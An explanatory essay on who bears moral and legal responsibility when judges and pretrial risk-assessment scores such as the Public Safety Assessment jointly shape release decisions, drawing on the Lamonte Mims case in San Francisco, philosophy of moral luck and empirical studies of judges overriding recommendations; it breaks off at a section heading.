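# Who is responsible when a judge and an algorithm both shape a pretrial release decision

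## How a risk score reaches the judge, and what "responsible" can mean

After police in the United States arrest someone and book them into jail, a judge soon decides whether that person will wait for trial at home or in jail. Letting the person go home, with or without conditions, is called pretrial release. In many courts, the judge first sees a score from a risk assessment tool, a formula that uses facts about the defendant to estimate how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score often comes with a recommendation.

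Some of these decisions go wrong. A man who would have harmed nobody spends two months in jail and loses his job, or a man whom the judge sent home attacks a stranger. It is harder to say who is responsible than it was when the judge decided alone, because a court employee filled in the score, researchers chose its weights, and a county adopted the tool. Some philosophers hold that in cases like this, nobody may be responsible. To assign responsibility, we need to know what each party does between the arrest and the ruling, and what we mean by "responsible", which people use in at least five senses.

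### The hearing

Pretrial hearings take place within days of the arrest. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), the sociologist Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and watched 50 hours of proceedings in one of them. Court staff said hearings lasted between thirty seconds and fifteen minutes, most often five. The parties speak in a fixed order. A pretrial officer, the court employee who has looked into the defendant's background, presents the risk score. The prosecutor and the public defender each summarise the evidence and ask for an outcome. The judge then talks through the considerations and announces a decision. One judge said the reports arrived only as the case came up, and Esthappan watched another get through six cases in half an hour.

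The judge has three broad options: keep the defendant in jail, release him with restrictive conditions such as money bail, a curfew or an electronic ankle monitor, or release him on little more than a promise to come back. State law narrows the choice. Illinois abolished money bail in September 2023, and a judge there can order detention only if the charge is on an eligible list and the prosecutor has petitioned for it. The prosecutor must then show by clear and convincing evidence that there is strong proof the defendant committed the offence, that he poses a danger or a risk of deliberate flight, and that no set of release conditions can contain that risk. *Changing Landscapes* (Segal, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), a court-watching study by a network that campaigned for the law, sets out these requirements.

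The new law changed the hearings. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties before and after it took effect. The old bond hearings lasted four to six minutes. Afterwards, hearings in which the state sought detention had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the county. Before the reform, judges gave no reason for between 49% and 88% of their bond decisions. After it, they always gave one when detention was at issue, which helps anyone who later wants to know why a person was jailed.

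Judges weigh the harm of jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent against the harm of a missed court date or a new crime. People in jail have poorer access to their lawyers, feel more pressure to plead guilty and can lose jobs and housing. Many are never convicted. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, half the cases with detention-eligible charges that closed in 2024 and 2025 ended in a conviction, according to figures that Segal and colleagues cite. In New Jersey, which nearly eliminated money bail, the share of people arrested for a new crime while awaiting trial rose from 12.7% before the reform to 13.7% after it, and the share rearrested for a serious violent offence in 2020 was 0.6%. But newspapers report the rare violent case, and several judges told Esthappan that they dreaded being the one who had signed the release.

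### From nine facts to a score

Judges in Illinois and New Jersey see results from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, developed it with a team of experts between 2011 and 2014 (Redcross, Henderson and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*). The PSA uses nine factors that staff can find in records without interviewing the defendant. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

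Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the programme that supports courts using the tool, publishes the points for every factor in its four-page *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). In an invented example, police have arrested Ray Tobin, aged 21, for theft. He has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction for which he served no time, and one missed court date last year.

| Factor | Tobin | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
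|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
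| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Points** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |
| **Result** | | **4 out of 6** | **5 out of 6** | **No flag** |

The row for convictions of either kind combines two of the nine factors. The violent-arrest column also adds a point for a violent charge against someone aged 20 or younger, which does not apply to Tobin. A conversion table turns the points into scores and a violence flag. Three or four points for failure to appear give a score of 4, seven or eight points for a new arrest give a score of 5, and four or more points for a violent arrest trigger the flag.

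Small facts can change the score. If Tobin were 23, he would lose two points and his new-arrest score would drop from 5 to 4. If a court dismissed the pending charge last month and the pretrial officer missed it, his correct total is four points and his correct score is 3, not 5. The weights also have some odd consequences. A 19-year-old with a clean record who is charged with a violent crime can get at most three points towards the violence flag, which requires four, however serious the charge.

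The points descend from a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the probability of, say, a new arrest, the model has the form

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is a factor and each b its estimated weight. Raising e to the power of b gives the factor's odds ratio, the amount by which it multiplies the odds of the outcome. The developers assigned points according to these odds ratios and simplified them to make scoring easier, as Stanford Law School (2019) reported in a fact sheet on the tool. Odds ratios multiply and points add, so the PSA is a rough version of the model behind it, though one that anybody can check with a pencil. (Courts may not do so officially. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, to avoid human error.)

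Tobin's score of 5 places him in a group; it does not mean a 50% chance of anything. As the philosopher Jorgensen (2021) writes in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, such a score reflects how often an outcome occurred among people in a database who resemble the defendant on the chosen factors, and does not measure his character. In the places where researchers built and tested the PSA, people with a 1 on both scales succeeded on release about 90% of the time. A county that has just adopted the tool does not yet know its own rates.

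### From score to recommendation

Judges get guidance on what to do from a grid, separate from the score, that matches each pair of scores to a level of release conditions. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the grid to a local team that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, pretrial staff and police. Where to divide the levels is a policy choice. The guide describes the conditions as "presumptive" and discourages the word "recommendation", because the judge may know things about the case that the grid leaves out. Many courts and researchers still speak of recommendations, and call it an override when a judge departs from one. Alex Albright's research on Kentucky courts indicates that the distinction matters in practice, because judges respond to the recommendation itself as well as to the score.

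The recommendation that follows from Tobin's scores depends on who wrote the grid. New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) sets out twelve steps for staff. For a theft serious enough to permit detention, scores of 4 and 5 produce a recommendation of release at the third monitoring level, with a phone call and a face-to-face meeting every other week. Without the wrongly recorded pending charge, the recommendation would drop to one phone call a month. If the pending charge were real and Tobin had once served a jail sentence, he would have nine points toward the new-arrest score, which would become 6, and the recommendation would be "No Release Recommended".

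Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation behind the PSA, advises against that last step. Its rules for responsible use say the grid "should never include detention or financial conditions", because whether to jail someone is a legal question for a hearing with due process, and the grid should be used only after the judge has decided on release. New Jersey uses the same nine factors but does not follow this advice. After a state law of June 2022, New Jersey Courts (2022) directed pretrial staff to recommend no release for defendants facing certain gun charges, regardless of their scores.

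Judges often jail defendants with low risk scores or put them on electronic monitoring. Volunteers for Segal and colleagues watched 167 detention hearings in Chicago in May and June 2025. About three in ten defendants had a 1 for failure to appear and a 1 or 2 for a new arrest, which under the published weights means no pending charge, no convictions and no missed court dates. Judges jailed 58.7% of them and put another 21.7% on electronic monitoring. Segal and colleagues infer that judges do not appear to take the scores into account, but the figures are too limited to support that. The volunteers saw only cases in which a prosecutor had already asked for detention, two thirds of those cases involved gun possession, for which the PSA has no factor, and the low-scoring group was only about fifty people. In a response to WTTW News for *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed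 a Low Risk* (2026), the chief judge's office attributed the trend to judges and prosecutors using the discretion the law grants them.

Sometimes the score arrives too late to affect a release decision. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, a magistrate makes a first release decision just after the arrest, before staff have completed the PSA report. Redcross and colleagues found that most of the changes in release conditions after the county adopted the tool occurred at this earlier step. They concluded that the score could have had at most a small effect on how judges there set conditions. Blaming the tool for a particular decision therefore requires knowing that the person who made the decision had seen the score.

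### Which tools courts use

COMPAS, the best-known rival of the PSA, is a commercial product. Its questionnaire of more than a hundred items is longer and more intrusive than the PSA's inputs. Its maker has treated the weights as a trade secret, so nobody outside the company could draw up a table like Tobin's for it. According to Jorgensen, courts in Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming, California and elsewhere have used COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole.

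In 2022, the latest year for which Esthappan gives a national count, eleven states used pretrial risk assessment statewide, as did 228 counties elsewhere. At the turn of the century, twelve jurisdictions had such a tool. The Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), which runs the PSA's support programme, counted at least 35 California counties using the PSA, with two more about to start. Practice varies within the state. The Judicial Council of California's report *SB 36* (2024) lists 17 pilot counties, of which nine used the PSA, four a tool from Ohio and four a version of one from Virginia. Three of the 17 had no grid of release conditions, and some county agencies pass on the score without making a recommendation.

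Most of these tools are simple regression scores like the PSA. Esthappan describes the newest ones as using machine learning, in which a program finds predictive patterns in past cases, but the most common tools, including those in all four courts of the study, use factors that analysts picked in advance. A court using the PSA must use its nine factors and may not change their points, so the rules don't allow a learning system or a language model to adjust the result. The "algorithm" in a bail hearing is usually a short sum. That makes some questions about responsibility easier than they are for opaque systems, because an outsider can trace an error in the PSA to a particular entry or weight.

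### Who has a hand in the decision

Many people have shaped the ruling before the judge hears the case. A legislature decides which charges permit detention and may require courts to use a tool. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022), for example, requires pretrial staff to assess defendants and make recommendations. A legislature may also fund pretrial programmes, and the Judicial Council of California (2026) reported in April that the state's budget provides $70 million a year for them. A private funder, Arnold Ventures in the case of the PSA, decides what kind of tool gets built. The developers choose which past cases to learn from, which outcomes to predict, which factors to count and how many points to give each one. The county, or in New Jersey the state's courts, adopts the tool, writes the grid and is supposed to check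 that the scores predict outcomes for local defendants.

The remaining contributors deal with the defendant's own case. The pretrial officer looks up the nine facts in local databases and settles questions such as whether the current offence counts as violent. The prosecutor decides whether to ask for detention, sometimes under orders. WTTW News reported that the head prosecutor in Cook County requires her staff to seek it for certain gun charges. According to the court-watchers, prosecutors there often just read out the police report, so the arresting officer also contributes, without being in the room. The defence lawyer is best placed to notice a wrong entry, but judges in three of Esthappan's four courts complained that a shortage of public defenders left many defendants without a lawyer. The judge hears all of this in a few minutes and signs the order.

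### Five senses of "responsible"

In the version of Tobin's case where the pretrial officer missed the dismissal, the report shows a 5 instead of a 3. The prosecutor asks for detention, and the judge, citing the 5, overrides the recommendation of monitored release and keeps Tobin in jail. Six weeks later the prosecutor drops the theft charge, but Tobin has already lost his job. Who is responsible?

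In *The Relation Between Forward-Looking and Backward-Looking Responsibility* (2011), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished nine meanings of the word, five of which matter most in a case like this. Causal responsibility requires the least. The officer's slip is a cause of the detention if the judge would have released Tobin without it, but a crashed database could be a cause in the same way, and no one would blame the database. Responsibility for a role or task is forward-looking. Checking the court record was the officer's job before anything went wrong, and would have been even if nothing had.

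Answerability means that others can properly ask a person for the reasons behind a decision. The judge is answerable for the detention order even if it was a good one. Blameworthiness requires more, since a blameworthy person has done wrong without an adequate excuse and deserves resentment, censure or punishment for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it doesn't always coincide with blame. A state could require counties to compensate everyone jailed on a mistaken record, however careful the clerks had been. It could also shield a careless official from lawsuits.

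Philosophers disagree about how far answerability differs from blame. Gary Watson, in *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996), distinguished judging that an act shows what a person stands for from holding that person to a demand and imposing some sanction if they flout it. The sanction raises a question of fairness, because it seems wrong to make people suffer for what they had no reasonable chance to avoid. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued that being able to give one's reasons is a third kind of responsibility, since a person might be able to do that and still lack the capacity to grasp what others are owed. Angela Smith replied in 2012 that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, because to blame someone is already to demand a justification.

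The dispute matters less for a competent judge, who can give reasons and understand other people's claims, than for the unusual agents Shoemaker had in mind. On both views, the inquiry should start with the judge's reasons. If the judge in Tobin's case can point only to the score of 5, the next question is whether relying on that score was good enough. Van de Poel describes a similar process, in which a person has a duty to give an account and is to blame if the account fails and no excuse applies.

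### The control and knowledge conditions

Most of the excuses go back to Aristotle, who held in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that praise and blame belong to voluntary actions, and that force and ignorance make an action involuntary. Later philosophers turned these into two conditions on blame. The control condition requires that the person had a meaningful ability to act otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking.

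Suppose an Illinois judge releases a man who assaults someone a week later. If the prosecutor never petitioned for detention, the judge had no power to order it. She may still answer for the conditions she set, but she cannot be to blame for failing to jail him. Aristotle's example of pure force is a man whom the wind carries off, who contributes nothing to where he ends up. Few judges are in that position. More often they resemble his ship's captain, who throws the cargo overboard in a storm. The captain would never do this in fair weather, but he does choose it, and observers can ask whether he chose rightly in the circumstances. A judge with forty files and five minutes for each still makes her own decisions, though the pressure she is under affects how much blame she deserves.

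Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. Aristotle excused ignorance of particular facts, such as not knowing that a spear had a point on it, but not ignorance of what one ought to do. A judge who has never learned that her state's law presumes release therefore has no such excuse. He also did not excuse people who caused their own ignorance, through drink or through not bothering to find out. Tobin's judge did not know that a court had dismissed the pending charge. If nothing in the report suggested this and nobody mentioned it, she has a fair excuse, and attention shifts to the officer who should have checked. But the PSA's rules require the report to show the answer to each of the nine factors, so the words "pending charge: yes" were on the page. She should have known if the defence lawyer told her that the case was over and she ruled without asking anyone to check.

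## Finding out what went wrong

Whether Tobin's judge has a good excuse depends on how the wrong entry got into the report and what else she had in front of her. A release that ends in a crime also needs investigating before anyone is blamed, because a bad outcome can follow a good decision. A decision is wrong only if it was unjustified given what the people who made it knew, or should have known, at the time. Investigators should therefore work from the file as it stood on the day of the hearing.

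### Five explanations to check

The inputs are the easiest thing to check. An investigator looks up the nine facts again, adds up the points and compares the result with the report the judge saw. Some errors don't change the score. The false pending charge added three points and raised Tobin's new-arrest score from 3 to 5, but a man whose correct total was nine points would have scored 6 with or without it.

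Even if the inputs are right, the model's scores may not match how often local defendants offend. A single case cannot show this, because some people with low scores will commit crimes even when the model is accurate. To test the model, the county has to follow hundreds of released defendants with the same score and compare how often they offend with the rate among the people whose data the developers used to build the tool.

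The estimates can also be accurate while the grid attaches the wrong action to them. Suppose that jailing a man does an amount of harm D, that the offence he might commit would do harm H, and that the chance of his committing it is p. Releasing him has an expected harm of p × H, so jailing him does less harm only if

p > D / H

A grid that recommends detention at a risk of 5% or more treats one offence as at least as bad as twenty detentions. The people who wrote the grid chose that ratio, even if they didn't notice. The formula is crude and leaves out the presumption of innocence, but it explains why better data cannot determine where a county should draw the line.

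The next step is to examine the judge's own reasoning. She may have ignored a document in the packet, or followed a score that she had reason to doubt. The philosopher Rosebury argues that judging other people's decisions fairly requires separating avoidable from unavoidable ignorance, and culpable from innocent failures to use what they knew. These distinctions also apply to pretrial officers. An officer who misreads a clear record is in a different position from one whose database never contained the record.

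If the file passes all these checks, there was no error, and a small, known risk came true. An investigator has to be prepared to report that, even to a grieving family. She should also be prepared to find two errors in one file.

### The release of Lamonte Mims

Around 2:30 a.m. on 4 July 2017, San Francisco police arrested 19-year-old Lamonte Mims, who was sitting in a car with two handguns, according to *How San Francisco's pretrial diversion program led to the murders*, an opinion article in The Voice of San Francisco that draws on court records. Mims was on felony probation for breaking into cars at Twin Peaks, a hilltop viewpoint, and a court had ordered him to stay away from it.

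A nonprofit, the Pretrial Diversion Project, filled in the PSA for San Francisco's sheriff. One of its nine questions is whether the defendant has served a sentence of incarceration, and the answer on Mims's form was "no". ABC7 News reported that it should have been "yes", because he had served three months in neighbouring San Mateo County for violating probation on a burglary conviction. His six points put him in the grid's orange zone, which meant release with conditions, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*. Counting the prior sentence would have added two points and moved him to the red zone, which meant no release.

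On 11 July, Judge Sharon Reardon asked the prosecutor for his position. According to the transcript KTVU quoted, he replied that he had reviewed the assessment and that it appeared to take account of everything in his file. He added that Mims, if released, should report at least four times a week at first. Nobody opposed release, and Reardon let Mims go under "assertive case management", a programme of regular check-ins.

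Five days later, shortly before eight on a Sunday morning, a 71-year-old film scout and photographer named Edward French was taking pictures at Twin Peaks. Mims and 20-year-old Fantasy Decuir came up behind him. While Mims struggled to pull away the camera bag, Decuir shot French through the heart.

Nancy Rubin, who ran the nonprofit, admitted that the score was wrong. French's sister Lorrie told ABC7 News that Rubin wrote to the judges that a correct assessment would not have recommended release. Accounts of the cause differ. The Voice of San Francisco blames county systems that could not exchange records, which would make the error hard for staff to avoid. But KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* reported that Rubin promised the court to retrain her staff in how jail sentences appear on rap sheets, the printed records of a person's arrests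 and convictions. Her promise suggests that the sentence was on the rap sheet and somebody misread it.

One of the five explanations, a wrong input, is therefore certain. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, also objected that the PSA counts three violent offences the same as ten, and KTVU added that it ignores probation and gives no points for carrying a gun. These criticisms may be fair, but they do not explain this release, because the same nine factors and the same grid would have put Mims in the red zone if one question had been answered correctly.

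Reardon's own judgement is harder to assess. Rubin pointed out that judges receive the PSA report in a larger packet with the defendant's criminal history and rap sheets, so Reardon could in principle have caught the mistake. French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, recalled for The Voice of San Francisco that Reardon had called Mims dangerous before releasing him. This is one person's memory, reported years later in an article hostile to the programme. If it is accurate, she did not rely on the score alone. In her favour, the prosecutor had told her that the assessment reflected his file, and he did not ask for detention. A correct score might not have kept Mims in jail anyway, since she could have overridden the recommendation.

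San Francisco still has no good estimate of how often such mistakes occur. In a review for the 2025–26 financial year, the sheriff's staff checked 22 assessments and found them 98% accurate. San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), written as the court prepared to hand the work to the probation department, objects that 22 is far too few when the nonprofit completed 8,134 assessments in 2025. The 98% figure may also hide a higher share of faulty forms. It cannot be the share of forms without errors, because one faulty form in 22 would lower that to 95%. If the reviewers counted the nine answers on each form, they found three or four wrong answers, possibly on as many different forms, and a single wrong answer was enough to matter in Mims's case.

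### Who took the blame, and how the case ended

Lorrie French said the judge was "as responsible for my brother's death as the people that murdered him", according to NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect 5 Days Before Twin Peaks*. Higginbotham called the release "insane" and was angry with the prosecutor too. A spokesman for the district attorney pointed to the nonprofit's miscalculation. Another spokesman told NPR, in a story carried by KPBS, that the scores had been inaccurate "on many occasions". If the office knew that before July, its prosecutor had a reason not to vouch for this score.

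Rubin replied that the PSA was just one tool available to the court. Eric Siddall, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, blamed the tool's appearance of being scientific, which he thought made it very hard for judges to go against it. A New Jersey bail bondsman, whose business depends on money bail, compared it to a Magic 8-Ball. Jeff Adachi, San Francisco's elected public defender, said nobody can predict the future.

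The criminal case lasted more than seven years. In May 2023, the first jury deadlocked 10–2 in favour of convicting both defendants of murder but convicted Mims of robbery, Ferrannini reported for the Bay Area Reporter. A second jury found both guilty of first-degree murder in September 2024. Mims's lawyer had argued that his client took part in the robbery without knowing Decuir would use a gun, according to SF Public Safety News' *Jury finds pair guilty of first-degree murder of city photographer in 2017*.

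That December, a judge sentenced Decuir and Mims to life in prison without parole, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life*. They had robbed two tourists twelve days after the killing. SF Public Safety News' *Life without parole* reports that the judge said at the hearing that Mims had gone on to commit "pretty much the same crime", this time holding the gun himself.

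### Moral luck

Suppose that Mims had never served a sentence, so the "no" on the form was true, and that Reardon read every page in the packet and had good grounds for release. Five days later, French is still dead. An investigator would find no error in the file. Many people would still blame the judge more than if Mims had spent the summer quietly at home, although she could not control what he did after his release.

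Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the puzzle of moral luck famous in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the principle behind it, that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people who differ only in things beyond their control deserve the same assessment. Yet we blame a murderer more than someone who shot at a person and missed only because the intended victim tripped.

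Suppose a judge rightly releases 100 people, each with a 5% risk of offending before trial. About five will offend. If their choices are independent, the chance that none will is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so even a careful judge will almost certainly release someone who commits a crime. She could prevent the five offences by jailing all 100, but about 95 of them would not have offended.

(The 5% is only for illustration. San Francisco Superior Court found new arrests in 30.5% of the nonprofit's cases in 2025, while the nonprofit's own figures implied that about 6% of clients had reoffended, because it counted arraignments on new charges and probation or parole violations instead of arrests. An earlier study of the city's PSA put reoffending before trial at 55%, according to ABC7 News' *55% of alleged criminals released in San Francisco reoffended before trial*.)

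Those who think the judge is no more to blame in the five cases than in the other 95 can point out that she had equally good reasons every time. The philosopher David Enoch compares such choices to a basketball coach's decision about who should take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge how well the coach chose, given the odds, without knowing whether the ball went in. Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Someone whose act turns out badly may be responsible for more things, such as a death, without being more blameworthy.

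Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, argued that when someone decides under uncertainty, "how things turn out determines what he has done". For example, the Decembrists, who led troops in a failed revolt against the tsar in 1825, bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of their men. If they had won, they would have been heroes. Nagel rejected the tempting idea that there is always a decision good enough to rule out reproach whatever happens.

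A bail judge is more like another of Nagel's examples, a truck driver who runs over a child, than like the Decembrists, who chose to risk other people's lives for a cause. She has to decide about everyone who comes before her, and the law requires her to release people whose risk is low. Nagel wrote that if the driver is entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but need not reproach himself. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked and this contributed to the death, he will blame himself far more than if no child had run into the road. Nagel suggested that blame for negligence is roughly the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. The judge who rightly released all 100 was not at fault, so on this account she is not to blame, however serious the outcome.

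The two sides disagree mainly about careless judges. Suppose two judges each release a defendant without reading the rap sheet, and one defendant commits no crime while the other kills someone. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, defends the view that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian is more blameworthy than an equally reckless one who does not. By the same reasoning, the judge whose defendant killed someone would be more blameworthy. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that this view best explains why we resent people more, and feel guiltier ourselves, when harm results. On Zimmerman's view, the two judges are equally blameworthy. That seems fairer, but it uncomfortably implies that the judge whose carelessness did no harm deserves as much censure as the other, though she will hardly ever receive it.

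A bad outcome can still be evidence of carelessness. Suppose that of 1,000 releases, 900 are careful ones with a 5% risk of an offence and 100 are careless ones with a 20% risk. Then 45 of the careful releases and 20 of the careless ones end in an offence. Careless releases make up 31% of those that end in an offence, compared with 10% of all releases. This is a good reason to investigate when a release ends in an offence, but in more than two thirds of these cases the investigator will find that the judge was careful.

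Williams thought that a driver who kills a child through no fault of his own should feel a kind of regret that a bystander would not, which he called agent-regret. It may lead him to offer the family some compensation. Susan Wolf describes a related virtue, taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice requires. We would think less of a judge who was unmoved by French's death, even if she had released Mims for excellent reasons. Moore objects that if people should blame themselves more when they cause more harm, it is hard to deny that they are more to blame. But a person can feel regret without blaming himself, as Nagel's example of a faultless driver shows.

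### Why mistaken detentions stay hidden

Everyone could see what Mims did after his release. If Reardon had jailed a man who would have harmed nobody, there would have been no event to report.

| | Would offend if free | Would not offend if free |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge releases him** | He commits a crime, which may become news | He commits no crime |
| **Judge jails him** | No crime while free, and nobody knows what he would have done | No crime while free, and nobody knows what he would have done |

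The two cases in the bottom row look the same to an observer. If a judge jails 100 people who each have a 5% risk, she jails about 95 of them needlessly, and no one can tell which ones.

The outcome of the case doesn't help much. A conviction bears on whether the man committed the original offence, not on what he would have done while waiting for trial. A needless detention can also lead to a conviction, which then makes the detention look justified. In *Distortion of Justice*, Stevenson (2016) used the fact that magistrates rotate and some set bail more strictly than others, so whether a defendant stays in jail depends partly on who is on duty. She found that detention made a conviction 13% more likely, because people pleaded guilty who would otherwise have been acquitted or had their charges dropped.

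The missing outcomes also make it harder to detect a poor model or a badly chosen threshold. If judges jail everyone with a score of 6, the county never learns how many of those people would have offended if released. Researchers can estimate the rate for a group by comparing lenient and strict judges who handle similar defendants, but they can't tell whether a particular defendant would have offended.

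Some errors of detention can be found afterward. An investigator could find the false pending charge in Tobin's report without knowing what he would have done if released. But no crime prompts anyone to look, so a court that wants to find such errors has to draw files at random. San Francisco Superior Court gives 300 to 400 files as the usual target for populations in the thousands.

Being harder to see doesn't make a wrongful detention less serious or less blameworthy than a wrongful release. But because wrongful detentions rarely cause scandals, counting scandals will make judges look too lenient, and anyone who fears headlines has a reason to err toward detention. A judge may have an excuse for not knowing that a particular defendant was harmless, but she has a much weaker excuse for forgetting that most low-risk defendants are.

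### The offender's own choice

Harm after a release also depends on decisions by people other than the judge. French died because Mims and Decuir chose to rob him and Decuir chose to fire. Mims had gone back to a place that a court had ordered him to avoid, and the hearing on 11 July did not concern Decuir. By contrast, when a judge jails someone, the state itself does the harm, because deputies detain the person on her order.

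Lorrie French's comparison between the judge and the killers therefore fails as a claim about blame. Mims and Decuir set out to rob a man at gunpoint, while Reardon at worst failed to prevent it. But their guilt does not clear the officials, because part of a judge's job at such a hearing is to guard against what the defendant may choose to do, and pretrial staff are there to help her. If the officials were careless, they cannot excuse themselves just by saying that the defendant chose to commit the crime.

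The state owes a justification to anyone it detains before trial, because it is imposing the detention on a person the law presumes innocent. Illinois law reflects this by putting the burden of proof on the prosecutor. A judge isn't necessarily to blame for a needless detention, since she may have had strong evidence of danger that turned out to be misleading. The state's duty to justify detention also doesn't make the harm to French less important, even though a robber caused that harm rather than the state.

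The contrast is also imperfect, because some of the harm of detention depends on other people's choices too. An employer decides to sack a man who has missed two months of work. The man himself may plead guilty because it is the quickest way home, though few people would call that choice free in the way Mims's was.

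## Judging the judge: how much control and knowledge is enough

Several people had handled Tobin's case before the judge kept him in jail based on a wrong score, but only she signed the order. On the simplest account of responsibility, a wrong decision is hers alone, because the tool only advises and she decides. Nancy Rubin, whose nonprofit had miscalculated Lamonte Mims's score, relied on this account when she replied that the PSA was just one tool available to the court.

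### The case for holding the judge solely responsible

The law gives the decision to the judge. In Illinois, for example, a judge must make certain findings before detaining anyone, and a score cannot substitute for those findings. Many governments likewise let an algorithm advise but leave the decision to a person. Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, and his own example of oversight is a judge deciding whether to follow a pretrial recommendation. In May 2026, Spatola wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping "a human in the loop" was fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy. A judge who may reject the advice seems to have enough control to be blamed for the decision.

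The judge also acts last, after the developers, the county and the pretrial officer have finished their work, so nobody else can stop an error before it puts someone in jail. Tobin's judge could have asked the officer to look up the pending charge again.

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) starts from what a judge owes the defendant. Even if a program always reached the same rulings as expert judges, Susienka thinks a defendant it sent to jail would have lost something, because nobody would have taken on the decision as their own. She draws on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. To show it, a judge has to understand what jail will do to this particular defendant's life and still endorse the order. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A program cannot do this, and neither does a judge who merely reads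 out the result. Judges owe this duty to the defendants in their own courtrooms, much as doctors owe it to their own patients.

Part of her argument would also count against judges. She complains that a statistical tool produces "a report about people like me" when a defendant deserves a judgment about his own case. But a judge who expects a homeless man to miss his court date is also generalising from people like him. Her point about ownership is stronger, since it would hold even if the judge and the tool reasoned in the same way.

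None of these arguments shows that the judge is the *only* person responsible. A pharmacist who fails to catch a wrong prescription is at fault, but that does not excuse the doctor who wrote it. Under Susienka's argument, somebody must take responsibility for the decision, but other people may still be at fault for their part in it. The argument from the last chance also depends on an assumption that researchers have tested, which is that judges who can override a tool will use that power to correct mistakes.

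### What happens when judges override

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's own tool, like the PSA, gives scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and new arrests. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

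A judge can have two different reasons for overriding. She may agree with the tool about who is riskier than whom but want to release more people, or fewer. Or she may disagree about who is risky. Only the disagreement about who is risky tests whether she predicts better than the tool, so the economists compared each judge with what the tool would have achieved at her own release rate:

difference = M(judge) − M(tool at the same release rate)

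M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If the difference is positive, the judge's overrides increased that share.

The rate at which defendants would miss court or be arrested under the tool's recommendations is hard to measure, because judges jailed some of the people it would have released. The economists therefore compared strict and lenient judges, whom the court assigns to cases almost at random. They estimated that if a judge released everyone, 14.7% would miss court or be arrested. Among the defendants the tool recommended releasing, just over 80% of the total, the estimate was 13.8%. So if a judge releases about 80% of defendants and 16% of those miss court or are arrested, her choices have added roughly two percentage points to the rate expected under the tool.

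By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average they added 2.4 points. The other 10% did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% did worse than someone releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool lacks. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to cases in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. After such a case, they jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they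 released.

The method counts a judge as a bad predictor if she knowingly releases a riskier man because his children need him. But the law in that city does not allow her to consider this, and the result hardly changed when the economists weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society. A bigger problem for anyone assigning blame is that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show how well each one performs, so an investigator cannot apply the finding about 90% of judges to a particular judge. Still, the study is strong evidence against the idea that the power to override an algorithm is an effective safeguard by itself.

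### The Dane County trial

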